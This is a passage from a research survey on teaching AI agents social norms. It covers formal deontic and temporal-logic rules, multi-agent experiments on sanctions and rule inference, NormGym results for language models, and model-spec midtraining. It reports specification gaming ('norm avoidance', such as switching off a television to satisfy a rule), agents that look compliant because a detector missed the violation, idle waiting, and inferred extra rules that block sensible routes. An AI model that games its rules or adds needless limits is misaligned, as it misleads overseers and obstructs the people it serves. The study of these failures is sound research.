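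The road-crossing study compared separate models for each country, one model for both, one with the country as an input, and one that first grouped the data by similarity, regardless of country. Grouping by similarity improved predictions of which gap people would choose and what path they would take. This suggests that differences in behaviour do not always follow national borders, although for conventions such as keeping left, the country may be the most useful thing to know.

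A shared model that adjusts to what it observes locally therefore seems more promising than one that relies on a country's name. The memory experiments offer some support for this, but they didn't compare the shared model with a separate one trained on the same conversations. If people can write down the local rule, giving it to the model may work even better. In the etiquette stories, GPT-5.6 did much better when given the rule than when given only the country.

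## Agents given formal rules: norms in deontic and temporal logic

Logicians and roboticists have proposed giving agents written rules. People write each norm as a formula, and software checks the agent's conduct against it. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues argue that norms should be stated explicitly and separately from the agent, which then adapts its behaviour to them, because agents may enter social settings that were unknown when they were designed.

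The rule "never cross a waiting area" applies the same way in a new building because it does not depend on route lengths or floor colour, whereas a penalty learned in the clinic may.

### Obligation, permission and time

Deontic logic is the logic of duties. O(α) means that α is obligatory, F(α) that it is forbidden, and P(α) that it is permitted. Forbidding α is the same as requiring not-α, so F(α) is equivalent to O(¬α), where ¬ means "not". A vertical bar introduces a condition, so O(quiet | service) means that quiet is obligatory during a service. A permission is often an exception to a wider ban. For example, a care home might forbid staff to enter bedrooms uninvited but permit it when an alarm sounds.

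Many norms also involve order or duration, which linear temporal logic can express. Its formulas combine propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the vacuum cleaner is running". □p means p is true from now on, ◇p means p is eventually true at least once, and p U q means p stays true until q becomes true. For example, □¬bedroom is the rule never to be in a bedroom, and ◇(medicine ∧ ◇cups) is the instruction to deliver the medicine and collect the cups afterwards. A program called a labelling function reports which propositions are true at each moment.

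### From a formula to a penalty

Suppose that once someone opens a memorial service, the vacuum cleaner must stay off until someone closes the service. This formula describes a violation:

◇(open ∧ (¬close U vacuum))

In words, a service opens at some point, and the vacuum cleaner runs before the service closes. A standard procedure converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels one moment at a time and remembers only what the formula needs. If only one of these events can happen at a time, the automaton works like this:

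| Automaton state | Event | Next state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | Vacuum runs | No service | 0 |
| No service | Service opens | Service under way | 0 |
| Service under way | Vacuum runs | Service under way | r |
| Service under way | Service closes | No service | 0 |

The automaton's state then becomes part of the agent's state. A robot in the hallway with a full battery is now in either (hallway, full, no service) or (hallway, full, service under way), and it can learn a different action for each. Its reward at each step is the task reward minus r for every norm the step violates. After a violation, the automaton stays in "service under way", so it can register another violation.

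The same construction can record who arrived first in the queue for snacks. But the number of combined states grows quickly with the number of norms. With ten norms of two automaton states each, a building with 100 positions has 102,400 combined states.

An early system of this kind is the restraining bolt, named after a science fiction device. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) gave one set of features to the agent and another to the authority that restrains it. The rule uses only the authority's features, so the agent's designers don't need to have anticipated those features.

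The original bolt rewarded an agent for satisfying a formula. An agent also complies with a norm when the norm is not in force, so it may prolong its run to collect more reward. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore penalize violations instead. They also replace the table of combined states with a neural network. Each automaton adds only a few inputs, so ten norms no longer require a table a thousand times as large.

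### Instructions the agent has not seen before

An agent with a restraining bolt must still be retrained whenever the norms change. In *LTL2Action* (2021), Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues trained agents that can take a new formula as an instruction. One of their example instructions, for a smart home, is to open the living room window but stay out of the room until the stove is off.

Each training episode used a different formula. The agent received 1 point for satisfying it and lost 1 point for making it impossible to satisfy. After every step, a program rewrote the formula to contain only what remained to be done. For example, "eventually red and then eventually green" became "eventually green" once the agent had reached a red square. The agent saw the whole remaining formula, which helped it plan. Suppose it must reach a blue square and then a green one. Two rooms each contain a blue square,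 only one also contains a green square, and the doors lock behind the agent. An agent that plans only for the blue square may lock itself in the room without a green one.

The researchers drew instructions from sets of up to about 10³⁹ and found that the agents could carry out instructions absent from training. This kind of transfer is useful for norms, since a care home could give a robot its rules on arrival. But the new instructions only recombined known propositions. An agent whose vocabulary covered only coloured squares could not interpret a rule about a "queue".

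According to *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), the main drawback of LTL2Action is that the policy must learn what operators such as "until" mean. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, compared six methods under the same conditions. General methods that considered the whole instruction performed poorly as the number of propositions grew. The methods that handled many propositions better relied on simplifications specific to the environment and planned only one subgoal at a time. A care home would involve many propositions and many rules about the order of events, so it would probably expose both weaknesses.

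### The same norms in a shop and a factory yard

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, applied one set of norms in two different domains. In a simulated shop, a buyer had to pick up the goods, pay at the right place, and do these things in that order. The norms referred to abstract roles, actions and objects. A separate list, called the grounding, linked each one to something concrete:

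| Abstract term | Shop | Factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A robot called Robby | A robot called Forky |
| Get goods | Pick up | Lift |
| Goods | Battery | Box |
| Pay | Transfer money | Leave the box |
| Place to pay | Cash register | Container hatch |

The policy received detailed information only about the things on this list, which reduced its input from 162 numbers to 39. Almost all of the ten training runs with the smaller input came close to the best possible behaviour, but only one of the ten with the full input succeeded.

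When the researchers changed "goods" from the battery to a drill, Robby bought the drill without further training. They then gave the shop policy to Forky, which moved half as fast and had to lift boxes from a conveyor belt. Forky lifted the box and, in most episodes, took it to the hatch. Policies trained from scratch in the yard achieved almost nothing in four million steps.

This is direct evidence that a policy learned from abstract norms can work in a new domain, although Tomic and colleagues give no exact success rate for the yard. However, Robby's task consisted almost entirely of following the norms. It earned its reward by satisfying all of them, so it had nothing to gain from leaving without paying. The test therefore shows that an ordered pattern of behaviour transferred, but not that Robby would still follow the norm if breaking it earned more reward.

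### Learning the rule itself

People have to write these rules unless an algorithm can infer them from behaviour. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) searched for short formulas that demonstrators satisfied better than a randomly acting agent would.

In the first test, a demonstrator tried to follow the rule "always be in the good state", but each attempt to reach that state had a 1% chance of success. The algorithm found the right rule in all 20 runs when it scored formulas by what the demonstrator had tried to do, but when it scored them by what had happened, 18 of 20 runs produced a formula that nothing can satisfy. The difference matters for norms because considerate people sometimes try to follow them and fail.

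In the second test, a vacuum-cleaning robot had the rule "at every moment, keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The algorithm never selected this rule, because simpler ones such as "the room is always clean" explained the same behaviour. A formula inferred from demonstrations can therefore be as ambiguous as an inferred reward. If the robot could call a faster cleaner in a new building, calling it would better satisfy the simpler rule, but the original rule would require the robot to keep vacuuming.

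Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that people could apply the inferred formulas to new problems, but they did not test this. The best evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, whose learned formulas transferred fairly well to larger workspaces. However, putting a rule in logical form does not make it general. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes rules that researchers extracted from the behaviour of agents in a small simulated warehouse. Those rules generally applied less often in larger warehouses, though they described the agents' policies rather than norms.

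### Conflicts and exceptions

An agent with several rules may be unable to obey all of them at once. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) let a simulated cleaning robot suspend a norm, with a penalty for each time step based on the norm's weight. The weights were 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for preventing injury to people.

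In one scenario, there was broken glass on the floor while a person talked on the phone elsewhere. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, which carried a penalty of 200. The robot could instead interrupt the call to warn the person and leave the glass there forever. The expected penalty for interrupting was 3.96, and the penalty for never finishing the cleaning was 100, because each later step counted for 1% less than the one before. Together these were less than 200, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass.

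This decision depends heavily on the discounting. If each step counted for only 0.1% less than the one before, the penalty for leaving the glass would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. They also chose the weights by hand, although their later algorithm in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* infers weights from behaviour.

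A strict order of priority avoids such calculations but can stop an agent from acting at all. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, because its first priority is to avoid collisions and leaving always carries some risk. They instead searched for penalties that allow slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one. For a ban on eating ghosts in the video game Pac-Man, where each ghost was worth 200 points, the search produced a penalty of 1,637. That penalty suits one game and, like any penalty for violating a norm, could be too low elsewhere.

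Neufeld and colleagues also tested an exception, which permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Without norms, an agent trained with one common learning algorithm ate about 1.85 ghosts of each colour per game. With the norm and the exception, it ate 0.05 orange ghosts and 1.90 blue ones. An agent trained with a different algorithm largely failed to use the exception, and the number of blue ghosts it ate fell from 1.82 to 0.73. The researchers think this agent had difficulty distinguishing the ghosts.

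Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In the care home, staff may enter a bedroom uninvited when there is an alarm, unless it is part of a scheduled test. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, models such cases as arguments that defeat one another. The alarm defeats the ban on entering uninvited, but the test defeats the alarm, so the ban applies again. In the "Pinocchio" system, artificial advisers representing parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police use these arguments to decide which norms apply. A learning agent then trains on their decisions.

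People usually have to write the arguments by hand, and a new building may create exceptions that nobody listed. Alcaraz therefore adds an algorithm that extracts arguments from data. This saves work, but the exceptions then depend on the cases in the data, much as a learned reward depends on its training data.

Alcaraz also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms, for instance by changing the facts so that a norm no longer applies. A robot forbidden to walk in front of a television that is on might switch it off first, which would satisfy the formula but interrupt anyone watching.

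### Duties after a violation

Some duties arise only because an agent has broken another rule, such as the duty to apologize. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle about them, which is easy to adapt to a care robot:

1. The robot ought to deliver the medicine.
2. It ought to be that if the robot delivers the medicine, it tells the nurse it is coming.
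3. If the robot doesn't deliver the medicine, it ought not to tell the nurse it is coming.
4. The robot doesn't deliver the medicine.

In standard deontic logic, the first two sentences imply that the robot ought to tell the nurse, and the last two imply that it ought not to, even though the sentences seem consistent. Every possible obligation, including one to flood the kitchen, then follows from this conflict.

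One reply is to make the fallback duty conditional, as O(¬tell | ¬deliver). The best situation is one where the robot delivers the medicine and tells the nurse. Among the situations where it doesn't deliver, the best is one where it doesn't tell the nurse. The two duties no longer conflict because they concern different sets of situations, but the logic then needs further rules for deciding which duty applies to a robot that has already failed to deliver.

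Another reply is that the duty to deliver may end when the deadline passes, and the fallback duty may begin afterwards. This works when the fallback is to apologize, but not for "do not enter uninvited, but if you do, enter quietly", where the fallback applies during the violation.

Other logicians block the inference from a conflict between obligations to the conclusion that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that this means giving up or weakening principles that had seemed self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

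Neufeld and colleagues build on the logician Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 idea of defining an obligation by the sanction for breaking it. Each norm has its own violation formula, automaton and penalty. A robot that fails to deliver the medicine incurs one penalty, but it can still avoid a second by not misleading the nurse. If a single formula combined all the norms, the first violation would make it permanently false, whatever the robot did next. In LTL2Action, the episode ends at that point, so the agent cannot learn how to act after a violation.

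In the Pac-Man test, one norm required the agent to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, another forbade eating ghosts, and a third required it to stop for a turn after eating one. Of the two agents, the one that met the first requirement more often ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to stop after roughly one ghost in 340. The other agent always stopped after eating a ghost, but it failed to eat the required ghost in 12% of games.

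Written rules have an advantage in specifying fallback duties, the duties that apply after an agent breaks a norm. People who keep the norm never demonstrate these duties, but a rule can cover them even if nobody has ever visited the states where they apply.

### Recognizing a queue in a new building

The main objection to all of these systems is about grounding, the link between a word in a rule and what the agent observes. The table shows how each system obtained that link and whether its researchers measured transfer.

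| System | Transfer to a new setting | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Tomic and colleagues, shop norms | Measured with a new object and in a new domain | Researchers wrote it for each domain |
| Vaezipoor and colleagues, unseen instructions | Measured for new formulas | Supplied event detectors |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz, inferred rules | Argued for | Supplied labels |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz, weighted norms | Not measured, though the robot planned afresh for each scenario | Supplied labels |
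| Neufeld and colleagues, restraining bolts | Not measured, because training and testing used one maze | Supplied labels |
| Alcaraz, "Pinocchio" | Argued for | Labels attached to each state |

Suppose the first care home has the rule "do not take a snack until everyone who was waiting before you has been served". Its residents stand in a line, so engineers train a detector to recognize people standing one behind another. In the second home, residents stay in their armchairs and remember who came in first. The rule and its formula stay the same, but the detector finds no line, so the automaton gets no signal that anyone is waiting. The robot goes straight to the snacks, and the automaton records no violation, so the robot appears to comply perfectly.

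Small detection errors can have large effects too. If the detector misses the opening of a memorial service, the automaton stays in its "no service" state and permits vacuuming until the service ends. A detector that wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, independently at each step, has about a 95% chance of making at least one false report in 300 steps. Neufeld and colleagues warn that incorrect labels would cause both missed and undeserved penalties.

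Newer tests still have this problem. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) provides 19 environments because earlier tests of agents that follow formulas had mostly used one environment or a few similar ones. Its environments vary in their robots, sensors and movement of objects. However, it computes the labels from the true state of the simulation, so the rule's labels are always correct, even though a policy may fail because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

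Neufeld and colleagues defend the use of supplied labels because it separates learning to comply from learning to recognize things, which another program could do. When the robot jumps the queue, engineers can inspect the formula and the detector separately, whereas a learned norm reward may combine both errors in one number. They can also train the detector on images from many buildings, including images that contain no information about norms. This defence works well for words such as "patient" or "vacuum cleaner". A detector trained only in the clinic might still learn to recognize blue floors instead of patients, but engineers can fix this with more pictures of patients, which are easier to collect than demonstrations of considerate behaviour.

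The reply is weaker for words such as "queue", "interrupt" or "private". Philosophers distinguish regulative norms, which govern conduct, from constitutive norms, which determine what counts as what. For example, a community's constitutive norms determine whether a coat on a chair keeps someone's place in the queue. Two homes can share the formula for queuing and still disagree about who is next. Part of the local norm therefore lies in how the formula's terms are grounded, and more pictures of coats on chairs will not settle the disagreement.

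The sequence of labels must also contain enough information to determine the reward, which *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) makes an explicit condition. If the labels record only where people are sitting, no formula can recover the order in which they arrived.

The original restraining bolt suggests a partial solution, because the authority that imposes it supplies its own features. The second care home could issue numbered tickets and have the ticket machine signal to the robot who is next, so the robot wouldn't have to recognize the queue. This works for customs that a home can turn into a signal, but someone has to notice each custom first, and residents who have always remembered who came in before them may never think to mention that they do.

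## Multi-agent experiments: unfamiliar companions and communities

Whether a robot has jumped the queue depends partly on what everyone else in the room is doing. For a robot, people and other robots are part of the environment, and changing them can matter as much as changing the layout of the room. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out that a policy that works with one set of co-players may be useless with another.

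Suppose two delivery robots train together in a narrow corridor and score a point whenever they pass without blocking each other. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and which habit a pair learns depends on chance. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes a convention, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Every pair learns to score perfectly in training, but if half the pairs keep left and half keep right, two robots from different pairs will block each other about half the time.

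Researchers test how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners using cross-play, which pairs agents trained in separate runs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that agents may fail to cooperate even when they were trained with the same algorithm and only the random seeds differed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found no meaningful difference in compatibility between agents that differ only in seed and agents from independent programmers.

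One remedy is to train agents that don't rely on arbitrary conventions. This helps two strangers, but not a newcomer to a building where everyone already keeps left. The newcomer needs to learn the local convention, or to know several and choose the right one. *ConventionPlay* (2026) allows for such adaptive policies, which can follow different conventions with different partners. A norm reward that only gives points for keeping left cannot adapt in this way.

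### Held-out companions in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of about 85 test scenarios for groups of agents. Each scenario combines a game with a "background population" of other agents. The agents under test can train in the game for as long as their designers like, but they don't meet the background population until the test. In visitor scenarios, the background agents are the majority, so a scenario can test whether an agent notices the local conventions and follows them without retraining. Resident scenarios put the background agents in the minority and test whether the group keeps cooperating after they join.

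Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms for a billion steps in each game. They also trained "prosocial" versions, which shared their rewards with the whole group. Sharing rewards is a crude way to make an agent care about others, and the researchers specified it rather than learning it from people.

In the game *Stag Hunt*, prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the ordinary versions, but scored closer to a random agent when playing with strangers. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them. For example, suppose hunting a stag earns 4 points if a partner helps and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare alone always earns 2. An agent whose training partners always helped will learn to hunt stags. Among strangers who help 20% of the time, it will average 0.8 points, compared with 2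 from hunting hares.

In another game, agents harvest berries that stop growing unless someone cleans a river, and only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The main Melting Pot score counts only the rewards of the agents under test. The background population earned more, on average, alongside prosocial agents, so an agent with a poor score may still benefit those around it.

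### Learning to punish and to comply

Communities teach their norms partly by punishing violations. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how agents learn to do this in a simulated world of coloured berries. A berry was worth 4 points, but 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous one, the value of later berries fell to 1 point. The delay made it hard for agents to work out which berry had harmed them.

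In one version of the world, the poisonous berry was taboo. If an agent ate it, the others saw that agent change colour and could then fire a beam at it. The offender lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15, but an agent that fired at an unmarked agent lost 20. In another version, a harmless berry was taboo as well. The researchers call this second taboo a "silly rule", meaning a norm that people enforce although it doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare, like many rules about clothing.

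Groups earned more with the useful taboo than with no taboo, and still more when the researchers added the silly rule. The silly rule gave agents more practice at punishing, so they learned to do it sooner. Reliable punishment then made it easier for agents to learn which berries to avoid.

Köster and colleagues conclude that skill at enforcing norms carries over from one norm to the next, while skill at complying is specific to each norm. However, enforcement was easier to transfer in their simulated world because breaking either taboo visibly marked the offender, so an agent could learn to fire at marked agents without knowing what they had eaten. That cue is missing in a care home, where a person who walks in front of the television is not visibly marked.

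The payoffs also make compliance depend on which other agents are present. Eating a harmless taboo berry earns 4 points and being punished loses 35, so eating the berry raises an agent's expected score if the chance of punishment is below about 11%. An agent that avoids the berry only to escape punishment has no reason to keep avoiding it among strangers who don't punish. The experiment did not test this, because its agents all trained together in one population.

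In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues did not decide in advance what was taboo. Instead, each agent trained a classifier to predict from a single image whether the group would punish the behaviour it showed. The classifier learned from every punishment in the game, including those the agent had not witnessed, and it gave the agent an additional reward:

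- +α for punishing when the classifier put the chance that the group would punish at 50% or more
- −β for punishing when it put the chance below 50%
- 0 for not punishing

This classifier is a learned norm objective, although it rewards agents for punishing in line with the group rather than for behaving properly themselves. The agents learned to behave properly because the others punished misbehaviour.

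In one game, agents could replant berries in three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half of the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but everyone could gain by agreeing on one colour. Groups with the classifier came closer to agreement and earned more than groups without it. Some of these groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because the classifier reinforces whatever pattern of punishment arises early.

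Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers after 50 million steps. In tests where the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly, possibly because a classifier forgets what a violation looks like once the agents stop committing it. Freezing solves this problem in a stable group, but a frozen classifier cannot learn another group's norms. The researchers suggest that shared records of sanctions could help vehicles adapt to the driving customs of different cities. But in their experiments, all the agents learned together, and none had to join an established group.

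### Inferring rules by watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, did test newcomers. Their learner assumes that everyone else knows a shared set of rules and follows them while pursuing their own interests. If somebody passes up an easy gain, a rule may be the reason. The learner has a list of candidate rules and updates its belief in each one by Bayes' rule:

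P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) · P(norm)

To calculate P(action | norm), the learner works out how valuable each action would be to the other agent if the norm were in force. It assumes that the probability of an action increases exponentially with this value.

Take the clinic again, with its direct route of 4 steps and its detour of 7. Suppose the learner begins with a 5% belief that crossing is forbidden, and assumes that anyone who knows the rule treats a violation as 5 extra steps. The probability that a person takes the detour is then

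without the rule: e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.047

with the rule: e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.881

When the learner sees one detour, its odds that the rule exists become

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.881 / 0.047) ≈ 0.98

which is a belief of about 49%. A second detour raises it to 95%. If the next person walks straight through the waiting area, it drops to 69%.

This learner can infer a norm from a few observations, without sanctions. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method updates the probability of each candidate rule separately to keep the calculation manageable. In the clinic, "keep off blue floors" and "keep away from patients" predict the same detours, so the learner would infer both rules.

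In one experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents in a world with apple fields and a river that needed cleaning. The newcomer considered 68 candidate rules, of which five were in force. After 300 steps, it had accepted an average of 83% of the real rules with at least 95% confidence, but on average only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. This corresponds to about 13 accepted rules, four of them real.

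One false rule forbade moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and nobody appeared to break the rule. Such a false belief is harmless in the community where the agent acquired it, but the agent might refuse to move in a place with a dirtier river.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also simulated generations by replacing older agents with newcomers one at a time. A ban on eating too many apples persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from. The newcomers all stayed in the same kind of world and had a built-in preference for complying with norms.

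### A newcomer with a hidden norm

NormGym tests newcomers both in the place where they learned a norm and in places they have never seen. Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms in four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Fill the seats in order from left to right |

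The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café with five to nine other agents. Most of them follow the hidden norm, but at least one doesn't know it, so the newcomer can observe violations. The newcomer also has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step, a language model receives a picture of the scene and a text description of everyone's position, chooses a move, and writes down its hypothesis about the norm.

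The model then uses its last statement of each norm, unchanged, in three new episodes in the café and three in another layout, such as a bank or library. To succeed, it must complete both errands without any violations.

| Agent | Success in the café | Success in a new layout | Errands completed in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
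| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Deep reinforcement learning, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Deep reinforcement learning, image-style network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Best human participant for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The human figure can't show that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5, because Li and colleagues report only the best human result for each norm. They wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people attempted two norms each from a set of 25, an average of four people per norm. If each attempt were a simple pass or fail, and each person had a 41% chance of passing, at least one of four people would pass 88% of the time.

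### Finding a norm, carrying it and obeying it

Most transfer experiments produce one score that combines finding the norm, carrying it to a new place and obeying it there. NormGym can measure these separately. When GPT-5.6 Sol knew the norm, it failed in only 9.3% of café episodes, so obeying was a fairly small problem. When it had to discover the norm, its success rate dropped by 46.7 points. Moving to a new layout lowered its success rate by another 3.3 points and that of Claude Opus 5 by 4.0 points. With 150 episodes in each condition, differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance.

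The main difficulty for these models was therefore finding the norm. Applying it in new settings was easier, partly because the models stored it as a sentence, and phrases such as "the left door" apply in every layout. The text description also gave the location of everything, whereas a care robot with a camera would first have to recognize the doors, seats and queues in each new building.

The deep reinforcement learning agents are closer to the usual setup, which combines a task reward with a norm penalty. Li and colleagues trained a separate agent for each norm, for a million steps in the café. Each agent earned 10 points for each completed errand and lost 20 for each violation, 5 for causing a collision and 0.1 for each step. Following the norm and finishing both errands would have scored highest, but the agents spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of café episodes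 they did nothing else. They had apparently learned that moving risked a penalty, but not what caused the penalties.

The agents' drop to 2.0% in new layouts is weak evidence about norms. Agents trained without the violation and collision penalties completed 100% and 98.3% of their errands in the café, but only 23.7% and 34.3% in new layouts, so they had trouble finding their way around an unfamiliar building regardless of its norms. The penalty also came from the true norm rather than a learned one, and the researchers did not retrain the agents in the new layouts. A learned norm reward might still have transferred with retraining.

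### What the models learned from

The language models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after someone else received a sanction, and hardly at all when others behaved acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It held this belief for 56 steps, while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, and dropped it only after receiving a sanction itself. In the Bayesian calculation for the clinic, a single unpunished crossing reduced the odds that the rule existed by a factor of eight.

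Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. Learning mainly from one's own violations harms the community, because every lesson requires breaking the norm. It also works badly for norms where even a single violation is unacceptable.

The models also often inferred extra rules. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% of the rules were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. For example, the model correctly described how people queued but added restrictions around the doorways and a display. Such additions may make no difference in the café but rule out the only sensible route in a library.

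Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying its companions. For eight norms on which it had a perfect score, they gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms. Its performance fell on the other two, which concerned forbidden doors. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queuing and right of way, although no sanction indicated that they mattered.

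Extra training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families. Training it both to choose compliant actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its success in the café from 0% to 13.7%, or about seven of 51 episodes. On separate test questions about the unseen norms, the same model judged violations correctly 83.6% of the time, up from 53.4% before training, so its better judgement did not reliably carry over to its own actions. Its beliefs still hardly changed when it watched other agents.

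The norm in NormGym is also unusually clear. There is only one, it never changes, the other agents are scripted programs, and everybody sees a sanction immediately after the violation. In a care home, a resident may say nothing at the time and complain to a nurse that evening, or may scowl for an unrelated reason. A newcomer would have to work out which of many actions had caused offence, if any had. Scores would probably be lower under those conditions, although people might also explain the norm, which NormGym's agents never do.

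### Norm principles written into a reward

Researchers can also extract general principles from people's interactions and put them into the reward, as Yang, Liu and colleagues did in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*. Ninety-six people played 3,456 rounds of the pedestrian-vehicle game, in which each player tried to cross an intersection first. Players began with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross won another 50, and a collision left the pedestrian with −150 and the vehicle with −100.

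In the best games, it was soon clear who would cross first, one player's willingness to yield matched the other's claim to priority, and the player with the better position or speed usually went ahead. Yang and colleagues called these principles outcome predictability, value alignment and advantage awareness, and added them to one agent's task reward roughly as follows:

R = R_task + 0.010 · ΔW/100 − 0.010 · max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 · |S − 90|/90

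ΔW is the change in the two players' expected combined score. E is the uncertainty about the outcome, accumulated over the game, and 5.27 is the level that separated the best human games from the others. S is the sum of the two players' angles, each of which runs from 0° (selfish behaviour) to 90° (altruistic behaviour). A sum well below 90° means both players are racing ahead, and one well above it means both are holding back.

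By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.05 for the agent with the norm terms and 0.15 for the agent trained on the task reward alone. In a tournament of ten policies, the agent with the norm terms had the highest score and the highest combined score with its partners. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the norm terms, but they also doubled the weight on collision risk in that agent's reward, from 0.015 to 0.030, which may explain some of the improvement in safety. The reward formula also has no separate term for advantage awareness.

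The tournament was also not a strong test with strangers, because most of the agent's opponents were of the same two kinds it had practised against in training, policies distilled from human play and from language models. A better test paired real people with a related agent, which imitated a language model that had the three principles in its instructions. These pairs scored 43% more in total than pairs of people did, and nearly four times as much as people paired with an agent distilled from the same model without the principles.

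The principles therefore worked with human partners, but only in the game that had produced them. They may apply widely, since most people probably like to know who is going first. The rule for deciding who has the advantage depends more on local custom. In a town where drivers always stop for pedestrians, an agent that claims priority because its car is closer and faster would be predictable but would violate the local norm.

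## Fine-tuning experiments: teaching the reasons for a norm or only the behaviour

Several research groups hypothesize that a language model that learns why a norm holds will extend it correctly to cases its training left out. Knowing the reason for a norm can help people in the same way. A visiting driver who knows only that drivers in a town stop for pedestrians may not know what to do about someone pushing a bicycle across the road, but can work it out after learning that drivers stop because cars can easily hurt people on foot.

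A rival hypothesis is that more rules and more examples work just as well as explaining the reasons. A list that mentions bicycles, wheelchairs and prams leaves little to interpret. Reasons can also be vague or misleading. For example, a driver who thinks the norm exists only to prevent injuries might not stop for a pedestrian who could easily step back.

Researchers have tested these hypotheses on language models that learn from text. The training changes the model's behaviour and usually produces no separate norm reward that engineers could reuse to train another agent, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned norm objectives. Much of the training also consists of examples to imitate, which don't teach the model to treat breaking a norm as a penalty worth accepting for a large enough gain, as a reward can.

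### Two values from the same cheese preferences

Some AI companies publish a document that describes how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers usually teach the contents by fine-tuning the model on example conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage called midtraining before the fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

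Their first experiment used preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences may favour affordable things or American things, or may just have particular tastes in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then trained both on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

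The cheese conversations are ambiguous in the same way as the clinic demonstrations, which fit either a rule about blue floors or a rule about patients. The documents supplied the intended explanation. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

However, documents that favour American culture could make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked for this by repeating the experiment with six models and calculating

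interaction = (both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

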